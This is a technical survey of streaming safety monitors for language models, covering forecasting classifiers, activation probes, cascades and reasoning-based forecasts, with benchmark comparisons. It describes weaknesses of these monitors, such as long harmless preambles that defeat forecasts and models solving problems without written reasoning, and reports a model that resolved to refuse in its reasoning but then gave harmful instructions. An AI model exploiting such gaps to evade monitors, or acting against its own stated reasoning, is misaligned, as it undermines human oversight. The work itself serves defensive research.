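Forecasting classifiers predate streaming safety monitors. *FUDGE* (2021) describes one that reads a prefix and predicts whether the finished text will have some attribute, such as formality. The system uses these predictions to steer the text, favouring tokens that make the attribute more likely. In one example, while steering text towards the topic of space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship". "Ship" wasn't on its list of space words, but words on the list could easily follow the phrase.

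Training can use a single outcome per prefix instead of several rollouts. To estimate the probabilities of various events, Re and colleagues paired each sampled prefix with the outcome of the text it came from. Each label is crude, but if a prefix occurs in many answers and 40% of them turn out harmful, predicting 40% minimises the usual classification loss.

This qualifies the warning from Kavumba and colleagues against labelling every prefix of a harmful answer "harmful". If the training answers came from the monitored model in their natural proportions, the prefix "The" would occur mostly in harmless answers and get a low risk score. But developers usually train on curated datasets. Harmful answers are far more common in FineHarm than on a public service, so a monitor trained this way on FineHarm would rate "The" as much too risky. Rollouts reduce this problem because each prefix gets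 its label from fresh completions.

### What a perfect forecast would guarantee

Suppose a monitor always knew the exact future risk. The risk could rise or fall with each token, but its expected value after the next token would always equal its value now. For example, say the risk is 40% after "Open a window before you start." The next word is equally likely to be "Pour", which raises the risk to 70%, or "Wipe", which lowers it to 10%. The average of 70% and 10% is 40%. In general,

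$$r_t=\sum_a p(a\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_t)\;r_{t+1}(a)$$

where *r*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*a*) is the risk if the next token is *a*. This holds because drawing one token and then the rest of the answer is the same as drawing the whole continuation at once.

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player will on average have as much money after the next round as before it. *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (2024) gives the same short proof for the expected score of the finished image in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

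Now suppose a service halts an answer as soon as its risk reaches a threshold *c*. In a fair game of limited length, no rule for when to stop can change a player's average result. So if all answers start at risk *r*<sub>0</sub>, their average risk when they stop, whether through a halt or a natural ending, is still *r*<sub>0</sub>. Every halted answer contributes at least *c* to this average, and every other answer contributes at least zero. Therefore

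$$P(\text{the risk ever reaches } c)\;\le\;\frac{r_0}{c}$$

An answer that starts at 1% risk reaches 50% with a probability of at most 2%.

The threshold also limits how often a halt is a mistake. Each halted answer had a risk of at least *c*, so on average at least a fraction *c* of them would have become harmful. If 100,000 answers each start with a 1% risk and the threshold is 50%, about 1,000 would become harmful without a monitor. The service would halt at most about 2,000, and at least half of those would have become harmful. At most about 1,000 of the 99,000 harmless answers would therefore be halted, a false alarm rate of at most about 1%.

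This limit is the same whether an answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. By contrast, a monitor that errs independently at each token raises more false alarms on longer answers.

A perfect forecaster would also never miss a harmful answer, because the risk of a complete harmful answer is 100% and so must have reached the threshold by the last token. But the user may have read everything by then. For example, if a story has a 1% chance of turning harmful in its final word, and nothing earlier gives any clue, the risk stays at 1% until that word and then jumps to 100%.

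Real scores are noisy, and noise weakens these guarantees. Suppose the true risk stays at 25%, and the monitor estimates it from 16 new rollouts at each check and halts if the estimate reaches 50%. The chance of getting the eight or more harmful rollouts needed for a halt is 2.7% at any one check, but the chance of this happening at least once in 50 checks is about 75%. A score can therefore be right on average at every position and still be misleading when it first crosses a threshold.

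The guarantees also depend on how the software draws tokens. With greedy decoding, each prefix has only one possible continuation, so the exact risk is already either 0 or 100% before the model has written anything. Rollouts at a higher temperature would give some value in between, but that is the risk of a different system.

### StreamGuard

StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues published in April 2026, is a classifier trained on rollouts. For each selected prefix, they drew four completions from each of four models, the smaller and larger versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The largest Qwen3Guard model for complete text classified all 16 completions, and the average result became a "soft" training target, which can take any value between 0 and 1. At the last token of an answer, the target is the answer's actual label.

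Rollouts for long answers take a lot of compute, so some datasets have dense labels for the opening of each answer and sparser labels for the rest. The finished monitor reads only text and gives a risk score after every token. It flags an answer after two consecutive scores above 0.5.

They tested StreamGuard on the 813 harmful answers in which Qwen's annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. An alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. The largest StreamGuard, with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 97.5, against 95.9 for the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode, which looks for the first unsafe token. The table also includes four variants of StreamGuard trained on different targets. Its last column gives false alarms on a separate set of harmless answers that share many words with harmful requests.

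| | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 8 billion | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Target is the highest of the 16 verdicts | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Target is the lowest of the 16 verdicts | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| All rollouts from Llama 3, 8 billion | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
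| All rollouts from Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

A monitor can score well on the timing test without being able to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Every answer in the test is harmful, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on how many answers the monitor catches. Any alarm before the harm counts as on time, however early it comes. A monitor that flagged every answer at the second token would get a perfect score, so the timing scores need to be read alongside the false alarm column.

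The test also provides little evidence about harm that comes late. The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the answers, so a monitor has to read past a harmless opening sentence in only about 73 answers. An early warning would be most valuable in those answers, but Kavumba and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers than Qwen3Guard-Stream but was late about as often. Its 2.7-point lead in on-time alarms, or about 22 answers, therefore comes from catching more harmful answers, not from catching them sooner. The two monitors also differ in their base models and training data, so the lead may not be due to forecasting.

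Comparing the monitor trained on the average verdict with the variant trained on the lowest gives better evidence that forecasting helps with timing. The two differ only in their training target. The variant's target is high only if all 16 completions are harmful, so it learns to wait until harm is nearly certain. Training on the average instead raised the share of answers caught on time from 82.5% to 92.6% and cut the share caught late from 9.0% to 2.5%, while false alarms rose only from 4.1% to 4.5%.

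StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9 on six ordinary benchmarks for answers, compared with 80.4 for the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream. The Qwen monitor that reads complete answers scored 83.6, so forecasting didn't remove the disadvantage of judging partial text.

### Rollouts from other models

StreamGuard's targets describe the average behavior of four models, but a service usually runs a single model that may not be one of the four. The martingale guarantees hold only if the forecast matches the behavior of the model generating the answer.

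Models differ a good deal in which prompts draw harmful answers from them. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 509 of the 6,000 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models. Of these, 18 (3.5%) drew one from all seven, while 159 drew one from exactly one model. Some failures were shared within a model family. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful answers and none of the others did.

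Suppose that, after a given opening, one of the four models in a rollout pool goes on to give harmful instructions 80% of the time and the other three never do. The pooled risk is 20%. A service that halts at 50% would let the dangerous model continue, while one that halts at 15% would needlessly halt the other three.

The mismatch is probably worst near the start of an answer. Once the model has written "Sure, here are the steps", the text shows that it has complied, so it matters less which model is writing. When the answer so far is only "The", the risk depends almost entirely on the prompt and the model. Borrowed rollouts are therefore least reliable early on, when a forecast could avoid generating the most text.

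The last two rows of the table show that the choice of rollout model also matters in practice. The monitor caught 85.9% of the harmful answers on time when all rollouts came from Qwen2.5, and 93.8% when they all came from Llama 3. Kavumba and colleagues advise against rollout models that refuse too readily, which would hide risk, or that make every opening look dangerous. They used a mixture so that no single model's tendencies would dominate, and it had the best average F1 on the ordinary benchmarks. A mixture may be a sensible compromise for a company that sells one monitor for use with many models.

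In principle, borrowed rollouts can be corrected with importance sampling, which Re and colleagues describe. Each verdict is multiplied by the probability of the continuation under the monitored model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The average is then right for the monitored model, as long as the other model could have produced every harmful continuation. But this ratio is a product over all the tokens. If the monitored model gives each token of some continuation a probability just 5% higher, the ratio after 200 tokens is about 17,000. A few completions would then dominate the average, and 16 would be far too few.

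### ProbGuard and the first ten tokens

Sampling from the model that wrote the prefix is simpler. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model completed each of its own prefixes, which were 5 to 15 tokens long, 16 times at a temperature of 1.0, with up to 512 new tokens per completion. A classifier called CalibEval judged the completions.

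At each step, ProbGuard receives the 50 most likely candidate tokens and their probabilities, rather than only the chosen token. If a model begins its answer with "I" after giving "Sure" a probability of 45%, a monitor that reads only the text can't detect how close the model came to complying. To work with different models, ProbGuard converts each candidate into the list of numbers that its own base model uses for the same text, then averages these lists, weighted by probability.

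Huang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the risk estimated from 16 rollouts. Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores after ten tokens for prompts from three safety datasets, with the best score among 13 competing methods in brackets.

| Monitored model | PKU | WildGuard | SEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0141 (0.1151) | 0.0215 (0.1172) | 0.0563 (0.2112) |
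| Llama 3 8B | 0.0227 (0.0881) | 0.0328 (0.0838) | 0.0690 (0.1338) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0043 (0.0101) | 0.0117 (0.0391) | 0.0272 (0.0697) |

Even a perfect forecaster wouldn't score zero, because the risk estimates used for scoring are noisy. With 16 rollouts, the noise adds at most 0.125², or 0.0156, to the score. Three of ProbGuard's nine scores are below that limit. The noise is usually smaller, since many prefixes have a risk near 0 or 1. For Qwen3-8B on PKU, Huang and colleagues compared estimates from 16 rollouts with estimates from 128, and the differences suggest noise of about 0.005. That leaves about 0.009 of forecasting error, so the forecasts are typically off by nine or ten percentage points. On SEval, noise can explain only a small part of the score, and the typical error for the same model is at least 20 percentage points.

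More rollouts would reduce sampling noise but not the judge's mistakes. On labelled PKU answers, CalibEval wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless ones and missed 5.6% of the harmful ones. If it errs at the same rate on rollouts, a prefix with no risk would get an average risk estimate of about 6%. The Brier scores don't reflect these errors, because CalibEval also judged the completions used in the test.

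ProbGuard outperforms its competitors by a wide margin partly because the tasks differ. Most of the others were built to detect existing harm, so they should give a low score to an opening that contains none. Huang and colleagues also trained a version of ProbGuard that reads only the chosen tokens, using the same targets. Its Brier score for Qwen3-8B on PKU was 0.0159, against 0.0141 with the candidate probabilities included and 0.1151 for the best competitor. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from training on future risk. The candidate probabilities helped more when the monitor was transferred to Llama 3, where they cut the score from 0.0286 to 0.0227.

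*ForeSight* (2026) argues that output probabilities are weak and noisy signals at the very start of an answer, and proposes reading the model's internal state instead. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a monitor based on internal states did much worse, with a Brier score of 0.0886. Each paper is arguing for its own design, and neither result shows which signal is better in general.

Huang and colleagues tested monitors by applying six jailbreak methods to 200 harmful prompts, with Qwen3-8B as the target. Without a monitor, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on average. When ProbGuard could stop the answer after ten tokens, they succeeded 0.75% of the time. The next best monitor, Llama Guard 3, let 2.4% of attacks succeed, and Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor let about 4.7% succeed.

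These figures can't show how good ProbGuard is without a false alarm rate, since a monitor that halted every answer would reduce successful attacks to zero. The attack prompts and the 3,000 training prompts were all harmful, and the paper reports no false alarm rate on harmless prompts. ProbGuard's threshold was the one that gave the highest F1 on a separate validation set, but the paper doesn't report how many false alarms it caused.

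An earlier system gives some idea of what the false-alarm rate might be. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) also used the 50 most likely candidates, but only at the first five positions. They noticed that models tend to be less certain of their first token under attack, and trained a simple classifier to detect this. On Llama 2, it caught 99.8% of successful attacks and flagged less than 1% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna, another open model, it caught 93.7% and flagged about 12%. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and factual questions, so harmless prompts on sensitive topics could well have caused more false alarms. A company would have to measure the rate for its own model.

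ProbGuard also forecasts only from the opening of an answer. Huang and colleagues tested it on prefixes of up to 20 tokens, and their rollouts don't show harm that begins more than 512 tokens after the prefix. Mishra and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about a monitor can ask for a harmless preamble. A good forecast should still work if the preamble is short, because the rollouts continue past it, but a very long preamble would defeat the forecast.

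### FreoStream's second look

*FreoStream*, from June 2026, uses forecasts to prevent mistaken halts, whereas StreamGuard and ProbGuard use them to halt sooner. A fast monitor, based on the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, checks each token. When it flags one as unsafe, a second model predicts in a few words how the answer will continue and reasons about the text as a whole. The system blocks the answer only if the second model also classifies it as unsafe.

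In the overdose example, the fast monitor flags "how to overdose". The second model might predict that the text will go on to explain how to prevent an overdose, in which case the answer continues.

To train the second model, the researchers cut answers off at random points and had GPT-4o summarize how each would likely continue and assess whether that continuation was safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each summary with what the answer actually said next, and the researchers discarded poor matches. They also changed the fast monitor's training so that it learns only from the part of the reasoning data that pushes its parameters in the same direction as ordinary safety training.

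The table gives the average share of harmless but sensitive requests that the system blocked and the average share of jailbreak attacks that got through. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers.

| | Blocked, GPT-4o | Attacks, GPT-4o | Blocked, DeepSeek-R1 | Attacks, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fast monitor | 28.4% | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.6% |
| FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% | 9.4% | 6.4% |
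| Without the second model | 28.7% | 12.0% | 20.9% | 6.5% |
| Without the change to the fast monitor's training | 7.1% | 17.1% | 9.3% | 8.7% |

The second model accounts for the whole reduction in over-blocking but barely affects how many attacks are caught. It can only cancel the fast monitor's alarms, so it can't catch an attack that the monitor misses. The improvement against attacks comes from the change in training.

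A written prediction of how an answer will continue doesn't give the probability of harm. If 40% of continuations are harmful, the single most likely one is probably harmless, and a model that considers only that one may let the answer continue. Sixteen rollouts would reveal the 40% risk, and a service that treats poisoning as a serious danger might want to halt. The paper also acknowledges that a biased or unstable prediction can make the final verdict unreliable.

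The second model runs while the answer continues, so the total delay stays small. But it may write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and the user could meanwhile be reading the text that caused the alarm. The experiments measured over-blocking, successful attacks and total running time, but not how much harmful text appeared before the second verdict.

### Halting an answer that is still harmless

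The main objection to forecasting is that it stops text that isn't harmful yet and might never be. An answer halted at a 40% risk of becoming harmful would probably have been harmless, and even at a 90% risk, one halted answer in ten would have been. The halt can also look arbitrary to the user, who has seen nothing wrong, and the same sentence may be halted for one user but not another because their prompts differ. Neither the user nor the company can tell whether a particular halt was a mistake.

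A higher threshold halts fewer harmless answers. If the forecast is perfectly calibrated and the threshold is 99%, at most 1% of halted answers would have been harmless. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where to set the threshold, which depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with losing a harmless one. However, real forecasts are imperfect, and when a monitor estimates a 99% chance of harm, it may be wrong much more than 1% of the time.

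Many services already reject some prompts before the model has written anything, which is more drastic than forecasting harm from the first part of an answer. Mishra and colleagues tested five classifiers trained on prompts and complete answers. Given only the prompt, four of them had a precision between 46% and 49%, so more than half of the exchanges they blocked would have been safe. Their precision rose to between 58% and 64% when they were given the complete answer as well.

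Developers can also narrow the forecast. One part of the monitor in *AERIC* (2026) predicts only whether harm will begin within a fixed number of tokens, so a remote possibility shouldn't trigger it. Another part lowers the score when it detects supportive or calming text, because a good answer to someone in distress can be emotionally intense. These measures don't eliminate false alarms. For its tests on harmful requests, the paper set the threshold to allow alarms on up to 10% of safe calibration examples.

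Forecasting is most useful for a service that shows every word immediately. It is less useful if the service holds text back until a monitor has checked it, because a boundary detector can then stop the floor cleaner answer at "ammonia" before the user sees the word, without a forecast. Even then, forecasting helps when harm builds up gradually, or when the harmless-looking half of a recipe is already useful to someone. It also saves the computing power the model would have used on an answer nobody will see.

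The existing evidence doesn't suggest that forecasting causes many extra false alarms. StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of the harmless answers in its test, almost the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream. This is a fair measure of false alarms because each of those answers did turn out harmless, although other models wrote them. The gap was larger between the smaller versions. StreamGuard with 3 billion parameters flagged 6.0%, compared with 4.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen monitor.

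A company could estimate what share of its halted answers would have been harmless by having the model finish a random sample of them, without showing users, and judging the results. If it halts answers when their predicted risk reaches 50%, and clearly fewer than half of the finished answers are harmful, its risk scores are too high. With a sample of 400 answers, the standard error would be at most 2.5 percentage points.

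## Early signals from a model's activations and reasoning

The monitors described so far work mainly from the text of an answer. A company that runs a language model can also read its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes at every token. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Either source can give a monitor evidence about an answer before the user has seen anything harmful.

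### Linear probes

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's activations, which encode the token and information from the text before it. The monitors in this section use the activations of the model writing the answer, whereas ProbGuard uses only the token probabilities produced after the last layer, and NExT-Guard uses the activations of a separate safeguard model.

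A linear probe is about the simplest classifier that can do this. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$z_t=w^{\top}h_t+b,\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*, from one layer or several joined. The list of weights is *w*, and *b* is a constant. The sum *z*<sub>*t*</sub> is called a logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%.

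The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives figures for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. The classifier also has to process each new token before it can produce a score, whereas the probe's score is ready by the time the model chooses the next token.

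Even so, the probe scores each word slightly after the model chooses it. In the floor cleaner example, the model computes activations for "ammonia" only after it has chosen that word, while it is working out the next one. A service that shows each word immediately will therefore show "ammonia", unless the probe has already raised an alarm.

### Why the scores are smoothed

A probe's score can jump at a single harmless word. Suppose a probe's logit is −4 at every token of a chemistry lesson except "toxic", where it is 5. Without smoothing, the estimated risk at that word is 99%, and the service halts the lesson. Averaging the logit over the last 16 tokens gives about −3.4, or a risk of 3%.

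Smoothing also delays correct alarms. If an answer turns harmful and every token from then on has a logit of 5, the average doesn't pass zero until the eighth harmful token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried several window lengths and got the best results at around 16 tokens. In live use they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average and so stores only one number.

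A probe that averages over the whole text can miss a short dangerous passage, because the passage hardly changes the average of a long text. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tested probes on prompts. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested. One that took the highest value of a moving average did much better, with performance between that of two separate classifiers that needed roughly 2% and 9% of the main model's computation.

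Because the labels cover only whole exchanges, an ordinary loss would train the probe to predict the risk of future harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wanted to detect harm already present, so they weighted the loss at each token by *e* raised to the power of its smoothed logit. A token with a smoothed logit of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a smoothed logit of −4. The probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening of a harmful answer as harmless, as long as it gives a high score later. In a harmless answer, most of the weight falls on the tokens with the highest scores, which are the ones that would cause a false alarm.

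### Kelp

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces a moving average, which treats every token alike, with a memory that learns which tokens matter. This Alibaba group is not the one that built the Streaming Content Monitor.

Kelp compresses the activations at each token into a shorter list and uses it to update a second list, the risk state *s*. The main step is

$$s_t=(1-g_t)\odot s_{t-1}+g_t\odot c_t$$

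where *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is a proposed new state, *g*<sub>*t*</sub> is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Kelp computes both *c*<sub>*t*</sub> and *g*<sub>*t*</sub> from the new token and the old state. When *g*<sub>*t*</sub> is near 0, the memory hardly changes, and when it is near 1, the new evidence replaces it. The memory starts from a summary of the prompt.

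The paper also describes an extrapolation step, meant to anticipate rising risk by pushing the state further in the direction it is moving. But in use, it adds only 1/2,048 of the latest change, so it can't anticipate much.

Kelp needs labels only for whole answers. Training labels the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. In between, it penalises sudden changes in the risk score and any decrease in it, so the score tends to stay high once it has risen, as with a bad prefix. Answers that are harmful from their first words are mislabelled at the start, but these seem to be rare. When a language model looked for the first harmful word in each sample, it found it among the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of cases.

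Li, Wu and colleagues tested Kelp on the monitored models' own answers to prompts from WildGuard and other safety datasets. The table gives F1 scores on WildGuard with Qwen3-8B as the monitored model. The middle column is based only on the score at the last token. In the last column, an answer counts as flagged if any token triggers an alarm.

| | Last token only | Any token |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 0.24 | 0.50 |
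| With the memory | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| With the new training rule | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Kelp, with both | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The memory greatly improved the final verdict, but it was nearly useless for halting until the researchers also trained the scores in the middle of the answer. A probe can evidently be accurate at the end of a text but too erratic to use while the model is still generating.

Kelp also scored far higher than the published version of Llama Guard 3, which scored 0.56 in the last column. But when the researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard on Kelp's training data, it reached 0.89 and overtook Kelp. Much of Kelp's lead over ready-made monitors therefore comes from training on the monitored model's own answers. On a second dataset, S-Eval, Kelp scored 0.92 and the fine-tuned Llama Guard scored 0.79. Kelp has 20 million trainable parameters, compared with 8 billion in the full Llama Guard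 model.

On FineHarm, Kelp had a false alarm rate of 3.6% and a miss rate of 0.9%, compared with 2.3% and 2.8% for the Streaming Content Monitor. Some of the difference is probably because Kelp halts at the first alarm, while the Streaming Content Monitor halts only after four.

Li, Wu and colleagues don't report a detection delay, but they show the scores for one answer about attacking computer systems. The scores stayed below 0.5 during an opening disclaimer, rose from 0.53 to 0.80 as the answer laid out a plan, and passed 0.9 once it reached technical steps. A threshold of 0.5 would have halted this answer at the start of the plan, but one chosen example is weak evidence of the average delay.

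Kelp added 0.43 seconds to the 22.7 seconds the model took to write 1,024 tokens, an increase of 1.9%. The increase was 2.7% for 512 tokens. The researchers didn't use the acceleration software that commercial services rely on, so the percentage could be higher when the model itself runs faster.

### PGuard

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Alibaba, addresses that problem. Its monitor is built into a serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once. Even a small calculation can slow the engine down if the graphics processors must wait for the software to fetch the result.

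PGuard reads activations from three layers and learns how much weight to give each layer at each token. One version scores each token separately. Two others also use information from earlier tokens, one through moving averages at several speeds and the other through a gated state like Kelp's.

To save time, PGuard can calculate a score only at every tenth token. Its memory still updates at every token, so the next score reflects the skipped text, and an alarm comes at most nine tokens late. This delay matters little in a long answer but more in a short one. In the 30-word floor cleaner recipe, "ammonia" is the twentieth word, so PGuard would score it at once. If one more word came before it, PGuard would not calculate the next score until the thirtieth word of 31.

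With skipped scoring and several engineering changes, the gated version reduced the server's tokens per second by about 1%, compared with 3.3% to 4.9% before. Across all versions, models and prompt lengths, the wait for the first token rose by at most 3.6% and the time for each later token by at most 3.1%. Adding a large separate guard model took up to 2.7 times the resources of running the model alone.

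The next table compares separate monitors with two versions of PGuard, both of which read a model with 9 billion parameters. F1 is an average over eight benchmarks of answers. The last two columns give the share of answers flagged in Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and WildChat, a set of real conversations. The researchers treat both sets as harmless, though some WildChat answers may deserve to be flagged.

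| | F1 | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard without memory | 0.795 | 0.15% | 5.44% |
| PGuard with gated memory | 0.860 | 0.24% | 4.69% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 0.830 | 0.12% | 1.94% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion (complete answers) | 0.866 | 0.46% | 3.94% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion | 0.782 | 1.48% | 9.06% |

PGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes entirely from S-Eval, a dataset that several of PGuard's developers helped create. On the other seven benchmarks, the two monitors average 0.857 and 0.858. PGuard also flags more than twice as many WildChat answers as Qwen3Guard-Stream. The strongest argument for PGuard is therefore that it comes close to the accuracy of a separate 8-billion-parameter monitor without the extra computation of running a second model.

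In a test where PGuard scored every token, 86.3% of its detections of unsafe answers came within the first tenth of the answer and 92.3% within the first fifth. Like the Streaming Content Monitor's figures, these are measured from the start of the answer, so some early alarms may be reactions to the prompt.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a system that protects Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its 2025 predecessor used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer without the prompt. The second classifier could miss harmful answers, because a prompt can change what an answer means. If a user has asked the model to call certain chemicals "food flavourings", the answer looks like a food recipe to a classifier that hasn't read the request.

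The new system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt and then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, always with the conversation so far. Reading everything with a fairly large classifier cost about 50% more than the old pair. To bring the cost down, Anthropic put a cheaper monitor in front of it, an arrangement called a cascade:

1. A linear probe on the generating model scores every exchange as the answer grows.
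2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
3. The system combines the two logits and refuses if the result is high enough.

The combined score is

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses when the combined score is above zero. If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the probe's logit is only −1 but the classifier's is 4, the score is 1.25 and the system refuses. The classifier can therefore overrule a strong signal from the probe or turn a weak one into a refusal. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage uses some computation but doesn't interrupt the user. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

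Anthropic ran the system for a month in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which usually means scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, which it would have refused. The 2025 system had refused 0.38%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes this as an 87% drop.

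A comparison within the paper gives a smaller improvement. It lists four systems, with costs relative to Anthropic's latest version of the old design.

| | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

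Refusals fell by about a third compared with the latest version of the old design, but the final system refuses slightly more often than the two before it. The refusal rates come from different models and periods, so small differences may not mean much. They also include correct refusals, and nobody knows how many harmful answers got through in live use.

The saving in computation is much larger, with the total falling roughly 40-fold, from 150% to 3.5%. The cascade first reduced it to 27.8%, helped by a newer classifier and more efficient software that together cut the second stage's computation to a third. The small first classifier accounted for 77% of the computation in that cascade. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no computation leaves about 6.4%, and sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of 10% lowers this to about 3.5%. Anthropic estimates that the whole system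 would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

People paid to attack the final system spent more than 1,700 hours without finding a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. The researchers counted an answer as caught if the system flagged it at any point, so their results don't include how long detection took.

In any cascade, the larger classifier never checks what the first stage lets through, so it cannot catch what that stage misses. Lin and colleagues measured this by adding a second monitor behind PGuard. On Alpaca, the share of blocked answers fell from 0.215% to 0.056%. On answers to jailbreak prompts, precision rose from 95% to 100%, but recall stayed at 86%.

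### Forecasting from unfinished reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a monitor has text to evaluate before the answer begins. If the service hides the reasoning, the user sees none of the generated text after a halt at this stage.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested how well partial reasoning predicts a harmful answer. They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, had the model answer from that point, and used an automatic judge to label the answer safe or unsafe. Their probe took the activations at the end of a sentence as input.

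Given the complete reasoning, the probe had F1 scores of 69 to 74 on three sets of requests. The best monitor that read only the text scored between 52 and 65, and random guessing between 24 and 33. These scores are for identifying safe answers, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones for harmful answers. The text was often misleading. In one example, a model concluded that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then gave harmful instructions anyway. Seven computer science students also tried the task, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. They said they had relied on superficial cues, such as the length of the reasoning.

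The probe's F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that it needs about half the reasoning to be reliable. But if the rise was linear, the F1 at the halfway point would be only about 63 to 65, which seems too low to halt an answer without a second check. They also chose models that had lost much of their safety training through fine-tuning on mathematics and science. Up to 75% of the answers in the data were unsafe, far more than there would be in a commercial service.

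These results are a reason for caution about monitors that judge reasoning by its wording. *SFCoT* (2026) describes a system that scores each reasoning step for dangerous wording, dangerous meaning and policy violations, and stops the reasoning at a clearly unsafe step. It rewrites each borderline step in several ways and checks how much the scores vary. A model may consider a dangerous idea in order to reject it, and halting it at that point prevents a good refusal.

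How early a forecast can be made depends on when the model settles on its answer. Some studies outside safety suggest that a model can settle well before its reasoning ends. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes could confidently predict a model's final answer while the written reasoning still gave no sign of it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the step after which the answer no longer changes. Finding that step directly requires cutting off the reasoning at every step and sampling an answer each time, so the method uses a probe trained to recognise it and acts only after two positive results in a row.

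*Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, found that a probe could not reliably predict whether a model would act or abstain until late in the model's reasoning. The paper measured how often the probe ranked a case of one decision above a case of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as predictions from the text alone. At the end, it scored 0.976.

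### When the reasoning isn't written down

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which uses "monitorability" to mean how readily monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. This meaning differs from the formal property in runtime verification. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

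One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports the institute's figures for mathematics. With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

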